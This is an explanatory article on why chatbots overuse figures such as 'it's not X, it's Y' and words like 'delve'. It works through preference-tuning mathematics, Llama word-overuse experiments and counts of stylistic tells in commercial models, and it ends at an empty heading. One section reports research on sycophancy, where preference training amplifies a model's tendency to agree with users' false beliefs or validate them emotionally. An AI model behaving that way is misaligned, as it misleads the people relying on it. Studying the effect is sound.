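# Stock rhetorical figures in AI writing: how preference tuning favours them and what they imply

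## The figures and how preference tuning works

Many readers now recognise the prose style of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on sight, and a handful of rhetorical figures account for much of that style. The best known is the corrective contrast "it's not X, it's Y". Linguists and machine-learning researchers have begun to count these figures, look for the stage of training that favours them, and test how they affect readers. They mainly suspect preference tuning, the part of training in which people or other AI models judge which of two answers is better.

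### The figures

In corrective antithesis, a writer denies one alternative and asserts another in its place. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) gives a typical example: "We do not sell products. We build experiences." The figure is one kind of corrective framing, which includes every phrasing in which a writer states what something is not. The table lists the main forms and two related figures.

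| Form | Example | What the writer does |
|---|---|---|
| "It's not X, it's Y" | "This isn't a delay, it's a redesign." | Denies X, asserts Y |
| "Not only X but Y" | "The dam not only stores water but generates power." | Asserts both, with the weight on Y |
| "X rather than Y" | "The council repaired the bridge rather than replacing it." | Asserts X, sets Y aside |
| "X, not Y" | "The fault lay in the valve, not the pump." | Asserts X, then denies Y |
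| Epanorthosis | "Thousands, no, millions!" | Goes back to a word just used and changes it |
| Tricolon | "I came, I saw, I conquered." | Lines up three parallel members |

These forms differ in whether they reject X. "Not only X but Y" accepts X and adds Y, while "it's not X, it's Y" rejects X in favour of Y. Totals from a study that counts all the forms together are therefore hard to compare with totals from a study that counts only one.

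Epanorthosis comes from a Greek word for a further straightening; Latin writers called it *correctio*. Boggia divides it into three kinds, following the French rhetorician Pierre Fontanier, who wrote in 1827 that a speaker may go back over a statement to strengthen it ("he is good, indeed excellent"), soften it, or retract it. Cicero used the strengthening kind against the conspirator Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome a century and a half later, considered apparent second thoughts useful because they make a speech sound unprepared, and so make the speaker seem less calculating to the judge.

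Boggia classifies the chatbot's "it is not X, it is Y" as epanorthosis, while the linguist Colin Gorrie, in *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, treats it as antithesis. The two labels are worth keeping apart, because Cicero says that Catiline lives before he corrects himself, whereas a chatbot's "this is not a course" often corrects something nobody had said. Antithesis doesn't need a negative. Gorrie's example is Alexander Pope's "To err is human; to forgive, divine", which leaves the reader to notice the contrast. He thinks chatbots tend to use the blunter kind, which spells out the contrast with "not" or "isn't".

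Tricolon, or the rule of three, is a series of three parallel words or phrases. Speakers often put the longest part last, as in "life, liberty, and the pursuit of happiness", where the parts have one, three and seven syllables. Gorrie complains that chatbots rarely call a thing efficient without adding that it is reliable and effective.

All of these are old devices with honest uses. The King James Bible, for example, has "not to send peace, but a sword". Gorrie objects to how often the devices appear. This can be measured as density, the number of times a construction occurs in a fixed amount of text, such as 1,000 words. Six corrective antitheses in a 3,000-word essay make a density of 2 per 1,000 words, or 20 per 10,000 words, the unit Boggia uses.

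### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, through a neural network and adjust the network's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Since human writers use all the figures above, a base model produces them too, at some starting rate. Boggia suspects that sales copy, motivational posts and landing pages push that rate up, but describes this effect as plausible and says nobody has yet measured it.

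The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model to imitate example answers. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, making a training set of about 13,000 items. Newer recipes use far more material, most of it machine-generated. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the openly published Tülu 3 recipe starts with about a million examples, largely text from other models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. A new model can therefore pick up an older model's turns of phrase at this stage, before any rater has compared answers.

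The third stage collects preference pairs. Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Lambert explains that the preferred answer only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. The usual label also covers the whole answer, so when a rater picks an answer for its accurate facts, the tricolon in its last line gets the same credit.

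Developers also often use a language model to compare the answers, which is cheaper than hiring people. Lambert notes that the balance between human and machine judgements behind the latest models is unknown. Both kinds of data can carry unintended biases. Documented ones include preferences for long answers, certain formatting, particular openings, and answers that agree with the user.

Developers then train a reward model on the pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how much raters would like the answer, as a single number called the reward. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some of their labellers and tested them on those of the rest, the models picked the preferred answer only 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

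In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. Both methods count as preference tuning.

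The most recent stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced as a final step after preference tuning. An automatic check scores each answer, for instance by comparing a sum with the known result. The score is the same with or without a rhetorical flourish, so this stage puts no direct pressure on style. *Tulu 3* used only about 10,000 prompts for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made the method central to training its R1 model, though it finished with a round that mixed verifiable rewards with preference rewards.

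By 2026 the training recipes had become even more varied. Several companies train multiple specialist models and merge their skills into one, and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish full details of their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot look up how much preference tuning a given chatbot has had. Preference tuning is still a good first place to look for an explanation of a chatbot's phrasing, because *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this kind of training as "largely about style of language", along with preferences that are hard to quantify.

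### From preferences to probabilities

Two formulas connect a rater's choice to a model's habits. The first is the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one unit for A gives about 73%. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing.

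A developer can also use the formula to work out the gap r(A) − r(B) from how often A wins. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A, which are the probability that the rater picks A divided by the probability that the rater does not. A 55% win rate gives odds of 55 to 45, and therefore a gap of about 0.2.

The second formula describes what reinforcement learning does with the rewards. If developers simply pushed for the highest reward, the model could drift into repetitive or broken text that happens to score well. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Training then aims for the largest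 value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the original, which limits how far it can change to increase reward. According to Lambert, most implementations in 2026 still control training with a KL term like this.

This problem has an exact solution. For any given prompt, the best possible tuned model gives answer y the probability

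tuned(y) = original(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the tuned probability is proportional to the original probability times exp(reward/β). Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation, which is short. The KL divergence is the average of log(tuned(y)/original(y)) over the tuned model's answers, so maximising the target amounts to minimising the average of

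log(tuned(y)/original(y)) − r(y)/β

Moving the reward term inside the logarithm gives the log of the ratio of tuned(y) to original(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Dividing that product by Z makes it a probability distribution, the reweighted original. The expression is then the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reweighted original, minus log Z, which training cannot change. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the optimum is the reweighted original.

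DPO is based on the same result. Solving the optimum for the reward gives r(y) = β × log(tuned(y)/original(y)) + β × log Z. When this is substituted into Bradley-Terry, the Z term cancels because only the difference between two rewards matters. This leaves a formula for the rater's choice in terms of the language model's probabilities, which developers can fit directly to the preference pairs. The arithmetic that follows therefore applies to both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model.

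### How a slight preference can become a habit

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one contains a corrective antithesis, and they pick that one 55% of the time. Suppose also that 5% of the original model's answers contain the figure and that β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO.

The reward gap is log(55/45), about 0.2. By the second formula, training multiplies the odds of an answer with the figure by exp(0.2/0.1), or, without the rounding, (55/45)^10, which is about 7.4. The original odds were 5 to 95, or 0.053, so the new odds are about 0.39. The figure's share of answers therefore rises from 5% to about 28%, even though raters' taste for it changed their choice in only one comparison in twenty.

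The factor of 7.4 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by its odds in another. The ratio of the shares is about 5.6 here, and the difference between the two ratios grows as the outcome becomes more common.

The exponent in (55/45)^10 is 1/β, so the result depends heavily on β. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.5 for summarisation, which lowers the exponent to 2. The next table repeats the calculation for other preferences, each from a starting share of 5%.

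| Raters choose the answer with the figure | Share after tuning, β = 0.1 | Share after tuning, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7% | 5% |
| 53% | 15% | 6% |
| 55% | 28% | 7% |
| 60% | 75% | 11% |

A 55% preference for the figure would be hard to notice while collecting the data. It takes about 400 comparisons that differ only in the figure for that result to be two standard errors above 50%, and real pairs differ in many other ways. The raters also don't all have to share the preference. If one in ten always chose the figure and the other nine had no preference, the average would still be 55%.

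Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a close parallel in which tired or distressed raters may come to favour emotionally validating answers. In their example, a fifth of the judgements shift by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall preference from 50% to 53% and opens a reward gap of 0.12. More data would not remove this gap, because random errors by individual raters cancel out in a large sample but a consistent bias does not. They present their numbers as illustrations and leave open how large the effect is in real systems.

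*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general treatment. It studies a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but its mathematics covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. (The paper uses β for the strength of optimisation, the inverse of its meaning here.) Training makes the trait more common exactly when answers that have it carry a higher average weight exp(reward/β) than answers that lack it. The size of the change also depends on p, the share of answers that had the trait before training, through the product p × (1 − p). Training of this kind can therefore amplify a figure that the original model uses occasionally, but cannot introduce one that it never uses. Applied to the worked example, the formula gives the same rise of 23 percentage points. In the paper's computational experiments on sycophancy, reward gaps were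 common, and the gap predicted which way behaviour moved.

The example depends on several assumptions, including that all else is equal. In real answers, a corrective antithesis may come with a confident tone, extra length or a vaguer argument, and the reward for those could far outweigh the 0.2 for the figure or reverse it. Shapira and colleagues also point out that under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate the average weight, so even the direction of the change may differ from what the average reward suggests.

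The calculation also assumes that the reward model reproduces the 55% preference exactly, on the scale that Bradley-Terry implies. Scale matters because multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by it, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains. Outsiders therefore learn little from a published β unless the developers also report how they scaled the rewards.

The 28% estimate also assumes that training reaches the optimum. PPO and similar algorithms only approximate it, and a run that stops early will usually leave the share somewhere between 5% and 28%. Repeated rounds of training could push the share higher. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons on the latest model and train again. If a second round started from the tuned model, and raters still chose the figure 55% of the time, the odds would grow by another factor of 7.4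 and the share would reach about 74%. It is doubtful that raters would keep choosing it at that rate, since they may well tire of a construction they see so often.

Finally, the example gives only the share of answers with at least one corrective antithesis. The figure's density could rise faster or slower than that share, depending on whether raters reward second and third uses in the same answer.

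The arithmetic shows that a preference too faint to notice can produce a conspicuous habit, but it is not evidence that any actual chatbot acquired its style this way. That depends on whether raters and reward models favour these figures, which only experiments can settle.

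## Llama experiments on why models overuse certain words

The most direct tests of whether raters' tastes shape a chatbot's style concern single words. In 2023 and 2024, "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" suddenly became common in scientific abstracts, and many people blamed ChatGPT. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have since run two studies on why language models favour such words.

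### The "delve" puzzle

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first compiled a list of 21 overused words. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024, and excluded those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". From the rest, they kept the words that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did when it wrote its own versions of 10,000 abstracts. Of the 21, "delves" had risen most, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

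The 21 words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so pretraining text probably doesn't explain their overuse. To examine later training, Juzek and Ward measured how predictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. On their entropy scale, where lower means more predictable, the base model scored 1.616 on human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's. The chat model scored 1.051 on human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's. Something after pretraining evidently moved the chat model towards ChatGPT's style, but the measure covers every word of the text and cannot isolate the effect on the 21 words.

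Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could easily be chance. The participants clearly disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. Juzek and Ward partly blamed their own materials, because they had told ChatGPT to work particular words into each abstract whether or not the words suited it.

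### Finding words that rise after tuning

For their second study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of a small Llama model. Llama 3.2-3B Base has had only pretraining, while Meta tuned Llama 3.2-3B Instruct to act as an assistant. The procedure had five steps:

1. They sampled 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and dropped those under 40 words, which left 9,853.
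2. They cut each abstract in half and had both models continue from the first half.
3. They used GPT-4o to strip repetition and chatty remarks from the continuations.
4. They labelled every word with its part of speech and merged its forms, so that "delve" and "delves" counted as one item.
5. They worked out how often each item occurred per million words in each model's output, and used a chi-square test to find differences too large to put down to chance.

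The base model produced 2.3 million words and the tuned model 2.2 million. The table shows some of the largest increases.

| Word | Base model, per million | Tuned model, per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 | 3,124% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

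"Radar" is on the list only because several abstracts were about radar and the tuned model, unlike the base model, carried the word into its continuations. The percentages for rare words are also unreliable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a text of this size. The list as a whole is more trustworthy. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also significantly more common in its continuations than in the second halves written by the human authors. The list also includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier researchers had named as overused by AI.

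### The rating experiment

Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters prefer text that contains these words. This time they let the wording vary naturally. GPT-4o reduced each of 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set. They removed abstracts that were too long or too short, and any with notorious words such as "delve" and "realm", which left 8,710.

They scored each version by adding up the percentage increases of its words and dividing by 1,000. "Revolutionize", up 1,160%, adds 1.16 to the score, while "of", up 2%, adds 0.002. For each original abstract they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps and similar lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. Since a single "nuanced" adds 8.3, one word could decide which version scored higher.

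AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the study recruited 400 people from countries there where English is widely used. Nine in ten were in Africa, and their average age was 30. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs, with the two abstracts side by side, and picked the one they preferred overall. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half the participants for failing attention checks, answering too fast or quitting early, which left 4,039 ratings.

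The participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained the family, gives a β of 0.1 for DPO. At that setting, one round of training to the optimum would multiply the odds of a high-scoring answer by about 2.6, enough to raise its share from 5% to 12%. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would take three or four rounds at the same rate. Meta did train in several rounds, but this estimate is generous because Juzek and Ward chose pairs that differed as much as possible, and the preference for any one word is presumably weaker.

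The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. A chi-square test gave a probability of less than 1 in 100 that a preference this strong would arise by chance, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from the same people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward therefore added a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between raters and between pairs. It gave the same 52.4%, with a z-score of 33.2, but that z-score measures the distance from 0%, and guessing would give 50%. The implied standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, short of the usual threshold of about two. The model also estimates a standard deviation between pairs of nearly 8 percentage points, three times the average effect, so raters probably had the opposite preference on many pairs.

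"Nuanced" rose more than any other word after tuning, yet raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had come to recognise the word, like "delve", as a sign of AI. Raters who had never heard this complaint might have judged it differently, but Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after the fact and had no such group for comparison.

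The high-scoring versions may also have differed in more than vocabulary. Juzek and Ward mention "It's not about X, it's about Y" as a pattern that might appear alongside the words and attract votes itself. They looked through the pairs and saw no clear sign of this, but could not rule it out.

### Raters and ordinary users

Juzek and Ward conclude that preference tuning is at least partly responsible for the overuse. If so, the training may have worked as intended, by matching the tastes of the paid raters. Those raters mostly live in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters and ordinary users may want different wording.

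This remains a conjecture, however, because no ordinary users rated the 30 pairs. It is also unclear why raters would like these words. One popular theory is that "delve" is more common in Nigerian English and similar varieties. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in 2024 when they checked a collection of texts from around the world, but the collection has only about a million words per variety, so it will contain few examples of such rare words. Age is another possible explanation, since raters tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT.

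The job itself may also encourage the preference. Hurried readers who skim an unfamiliar text may treat a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality, wherever they live. The experiment may understate this effect. It paid participants $15 an hour, whereas AI companies have paid raters less than $2, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*.

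Evidence from other languages makes a purely dialectal explanation less likely. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini continue news sentences and found that it overused verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages. A quirk of one variety of English would not obviously produce this, unless word preferences learned in English carry over to other languages.

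### Which stage of training is responsible?

Meta made Llama Instruct from Llama Base using supervised fine-tuning and safety training as well as preference tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that preference tuning is the most plausible cause of the overuse, because nobody has shown that the other steps cause it. They did not test this link directly by training a model on their ratings.

Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each training stage, which lets researchers compare the effects of the stages. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to "pick a word" about 200 times each. The base model never answered "serendipity", a favourite of many chatbots. After supervised fine-tuning, the word made up 14% of answers. Preference tuning then cut it to 7%, and the final reinforcement learning to 2%. Across 96 similar questions,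 most of the shift towards other chatbots' answers also came from supervised fine-tuning. Picking a word on request is very different from writing an abstract, and part of the change comes from the base model learning to answer questions at all. Still, the result shows that supervised fine-tuning can make a model favour a word and that preference tuning can then make it choose that word less often.

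*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports less consistent results for the Tülu 3 models. Habits from supervised fine-tuning sometimes grew and sometimes shrank during DPO, in ways the researchers could not predict, but they generally did not disappear.

Even cleanly separating the effects of Llama's training stages would not settle whose preferences matter, because raters' tastes could have entered the model before DPO began. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta used a reward model to select the best of several generated answers, then used those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

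### Two refined measures

Two papers from mid-2026 aim to measure the effect of preference tuning more precisely in six model families: Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) explains the method in detail, and *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) uses it to study where the overused words come from. Both use the first halves of 42,000 PubMed abstracts as prompts.

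Their first improvement deals with accidents like "radar". They take a window of 50 words from each continuation and record only whether a word appears in it, so a text that repeats a word twenty times counts once. A word's prevalence is the share of windows that contain it.

The Lexical Alignment Score is a word's prevalence in a model's text minus its prevalence in the human text. If a word appears in 18% of the model's windows and 10% of the human ones, it scores 0.08. The second measure, the Triangulated Preference Shift, brings in the base model as well:

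shift = min(tuned − human, tuned − base) − max(0, base − human)

Suppose a word appears in 10% of human windows, 12% of the base model's and 20% of the tuned model's. The tuned model's rate is 0.10 above the human rate and 0.08 above the base model's. The formula takes the smaller difference, 0.08, and subtracts the 0.02 by which the base model exceeds the human text, giving a shift of 0.06. If the base model's rate were 18%, the shift would be −0.06. Tuned models overuse "suggest" more than almost any other word, but base models overuse it just as much, so it drops out of the top 20 on the second measure.

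The top of the list now includes "to", "these", "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial", but not "nuanced". The new measures use differences in percentage points, which favour common words, whereas the 2025 study used percentage increases, which favour rare ones. Both are valid ways to identify different kinds of overuse. Ming and colleagues also found that tuning generally moved models towards words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance", which they tentatively interpret as a move towards prestigious language.

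When Juzek and colleagues counted all words, tuned models' word use was closer to human writers' than base models' was in five of the six families. When they counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, this advantage shrank in two families and reversed in four. Tuning can therefore make a model's vocabulary more human overall while adding the few words that readers notice.

Despite their titles, neither paper isolates the preference stage. The triangulated measure excludes habits that a model already had after pretraining, but it groups all later changes together. Ming and colleagues use "preference learning stage" for all the training that aims to meet human expectations, and they acknowledge that their measure cannot "disentangle instruction tuning from preference optimization". OLMo 2's developers publish a checkpoint from between those two stages, and using it in place of the base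 model would show what preference tuning added.

### From words to sentences

Tuning affects grammar as well as vocabulary. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to film scripts. They gave six models the first 500 or so words of each text and asked them to continue in the same style, then compared the models' continuations with the human ones on 66 linguistic features.

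The base versions of Llama 3 used most of the features at close to human rates. The tuned versions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini differed much more from human writers. They used present participial clauses (as in "turning the corner, she saw the bus") two to five times as often, and nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") up to about twice as often. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. Word choice followed the same pattern, with GPT-4o using "tapestry" in 23% of its texts.

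This seems to conflict with the finding that tuned models are usually closer to human writers overall, but the 2026 papers count every word in a single genre, including very common ones like "the", while Reinhart and colleagues look at grammatical habits across several genres. They attribute the difference to "instruction tuning", meaning everything between the base model and the released one, and say they cannot determine the cause more precisely.

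The results of the Llama experiments make it more plausible that tuning could also spread a figure such as corrective antithesis, but they don't show how often models use it. Tuning also doesn't push every feature the same way. GPT-4o uses words like "barely" and "nearly" more than human writers do, whereas Llama 3 uses them less. Boggia argues that if preference tuning can make models overuse individual words, it can make them overuse a whole construction, but calls this an inference. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of Mandarin, gives reason for caution because most of the open checkpoints it covers use "not X but Y" less often than human writers do.

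## Corrective phrasing in articles by ten commercial models

Unlike Meta with Llama, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini release only finished models, so outsiders have to work from the text these models produce. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 web articles by human writers with 90,000 by nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used corrective framing about 12 times as often as the human writers.

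### How Graphite counted

The human articles all date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they contain almost no machine-written text. Each model wrote an article on the same topic as each human one. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same prompt, which did not ask it to imitate human writers or avoid known habits. The results therefore describe the models' default style. An October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added a tenth model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared all ten on 9,974 of the topics.

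Druck calls an expression a "tell" if it occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones, adjusted for the amount of text. A tell can be a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a "frame", which is a pattern with gaps of up to three words, such as "less like a … and more like". Minimum frequencies exclude most expressions that would meet this threshold by chance. For example, Graphite's interactive chart shows a word or phrase only if it appears in at least 250 articles by one model or by the human writers.

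As with the rare words in the Llama study, the largest ratios are fragile. Claude Opus 5 used "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers. If the counts were 210 and two in equal amounts of text, one more human use would cut the ratio to 70.

Druck measures corrective framing by pooling several phrases, including "rather than" and "not just", and dividing each model's rate by the human rate. Some of these phrases are common in human writing, so the ratio should be steadier than one based on a single rare phrase. But Astra's ratio of 12 is for all the phrases combined, so Astra doesn't necessarily write "it's not X, it's Y" 12 times as often as people do. "Rather than" is probably the most common phrase in the group and could account for much of the excess.

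"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's name for metaphor and flourish in places where a direct statement would do. Claude Opus 5 scored the articles on 1,000 of the topics for mannered prose, from 0 to 100. Using one of the tested models as the judge is a weakness, although Opus 5 did not obviously favour its own articles. It gave them an average of 16.75, compared with 6.65 for the human ones.

The last measure, word-distribution divergence, compares each word's share of the text in a model's articles with its share in the human ones. It combines the differences into a single number, which is zero if the shares are identical. Because the measure ignores word order, it is weak evidence about rhetorical figures. A model could use "not", "just" and "but" as often as people do and still arrange them into far more corrective contrasts.

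### Each family has its own habits

Across the nine models, Druck found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of them unique to one model family. GPT-6 Astra tends to use corrective phrases such as "not simply". Claude uses "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as the human writers, and Opus 5 also tends to use superlatives such as "single most". Gemini uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often uses formal transitions such as "furthermore".

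The contrast between GPT and Claude depends partly on how phrases are classified. Claude's favourite comparison, as in "less like a machine and more like a garden", also sets one description aside in favour of another, so it is a form of corrective framing too. Among other corrective phrases, Opus 5.5 used "rather than simply" 32 times as often as the human writers and "is more than a … it" 98 times as often. A sentence like "A library is more than a building. It is a meeting place" makes the same kind of correction as "not just" without using "not". Any count based on a fixed list of phrases will miss some of these variants, and a model that learns to avoid the listed phrases may simply switch to others.

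Evidence from a very different method supports the idea of family styles. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell who had written a text, and the best of them, including Opus 5.5, recognised text from the three big labs almost perfectly. It also found that the models sometimes attributed the work of new open-weight models to OpenAI or Anthropic. That would make sense if the newer models had been trained on the older ones' output, which is common in supervised fine-tuning.

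These differences complicate the argument that preference tuning is responsible for the figures, since it would have to push different models towards different ones. The companies' raters, reward models or example answers would need to differ enough to produce Astra's "rather than" and Gemini's "highly". Graphite tested only finished models, so its data cannot show which of these matters.

### Changes between versions

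The table compares recent models on the broader measures.

| Measure | Human writers | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tells | – | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Mannered prose (0–100) | 6.65 | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |
| Word-distribution divergence | 0 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Em dashes, compared with human writers | – | similar | about 99% fewer | 88% fewer |

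Astra writes the plainest prose of the three models, but its vocabulary is the furthest from human writing and it shows the most signs of AI authorship. A model can evidently become more human in one respect while becoming less so in others.

The best-known habits have declined. Astra uses em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5, which implies that GPT-5 used them more than twice as often as the human writers. Opus 5.5 uses 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, compared with 2.92 for Opus 5. Druck also tracked 11 familiar features, including words like "delve" and "landscape". Their average strength fell by 21% to 50% across the three families, and Astra now uses well-known tells 29% less often than the human writers.

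It is less clear that other habits grew to replace them, though the overall results for the GPT family fit that idea fairly well. Astra has slightly more tells than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its divergence from human word use rose from 0.101 to 0.109. It is also further from human writing than the much older GPT-4.1. Astra now rarely uses em dashes, but it still uses corrective framing at 12 times the human rate.

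In Claude's writing, by contrast, the number of tells fell with each version that Graphite tested, from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. Mannered prose, however, rose by 19% between Opus 4 and Opus 5, then fell by 37% in Opus 5.5, to below the level of Opus 4. Claude's vocabulary also moved closer to that of human writers.

Individual phrases change much faster than these totals suggest. Of all the tells that Druck found in Sol and Astra, the two models share only 45%. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. A study that compares thousands of phrases will find some large differences that arise by chance or for trivial reasons, so the low overlap is better evidence than these examples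 that the habits change.

One possible explanation is that developers work on the habits people complain about. Druck told Franzen that he suspects they have "targeted evals", meaning tests for particular expressions they want to remove, but he called this a guess. In one public example, reported by the newsletter The Medium is the Message (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced in November 2025 that the company had tuned GPT-5.1 to leave out em dashes when users asked it to.

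### How much weight the study can bear

Graphite sells search-engine optimisation, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to AI-written web content. That is a reason to check its results, which readers can do because the company has published its lists of tells and the articles.

The choice of genre is a more serious limitation. A web article written to a bare prompt tends to have an introduction, a confident argument and a rousing ending, all of which lend themselves to corrective contrasts. The 12-fold figure may not hold for emails, summaries or answers to factual questions, or for web articles when the user asks for a particular style.

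Using older human articles keeps chatbot text out of the baseline, but human writing may have changed since 2022, which could explain some of the gap between these articles and the new AI ones. The change would have to be very large to explain a 12-fold difference. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted "negative parallelism", their name for contrasts like "it's not just X, it's Y", on web pages published since ChatGPT's release. Its density rose less than threefold, from 0.87 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026, even though the later pages include a great deal of AI text.

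The real increase may be even smaller, because the low starting figure probably comes from a small sample. The pages behind it were at most a few months old when the researchers' source archived them. The density had reached 1.88 by the second half of 2023 and has risen by only about a quarter since.

*How to spot AI writing* (The Economist, 2026) is a more direct check on Graphite's findings, with different human writers and a different prompt. Journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of the newspaper's articles and asked for full versions. They compared the results with the originals, 1.2 million words in all, and checked the AI texts against other newspapers and popular novels. ChatGPT and Claude used "not X but Y", "not only but also" and the rule of three more often than the human writers or the other two chatbots. ChatGPT also used far fewer em dashes than anyone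 else in the study. Both findings agree with Graphite's, and the result for Claude supports the view that Claude's contrasts are not confined to "less X, more Y".

The Economist concluded that AI writing becomes more like human prose with every update, but Graphite found that GPT's vocabulary has moved away from it. The Economist published its results in July 2026, before Astra came out. Regardless of that timing, Graphite's figures for Claude and GPT show that the direction of change depends on the model and the measure used.

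### Counts from real chats

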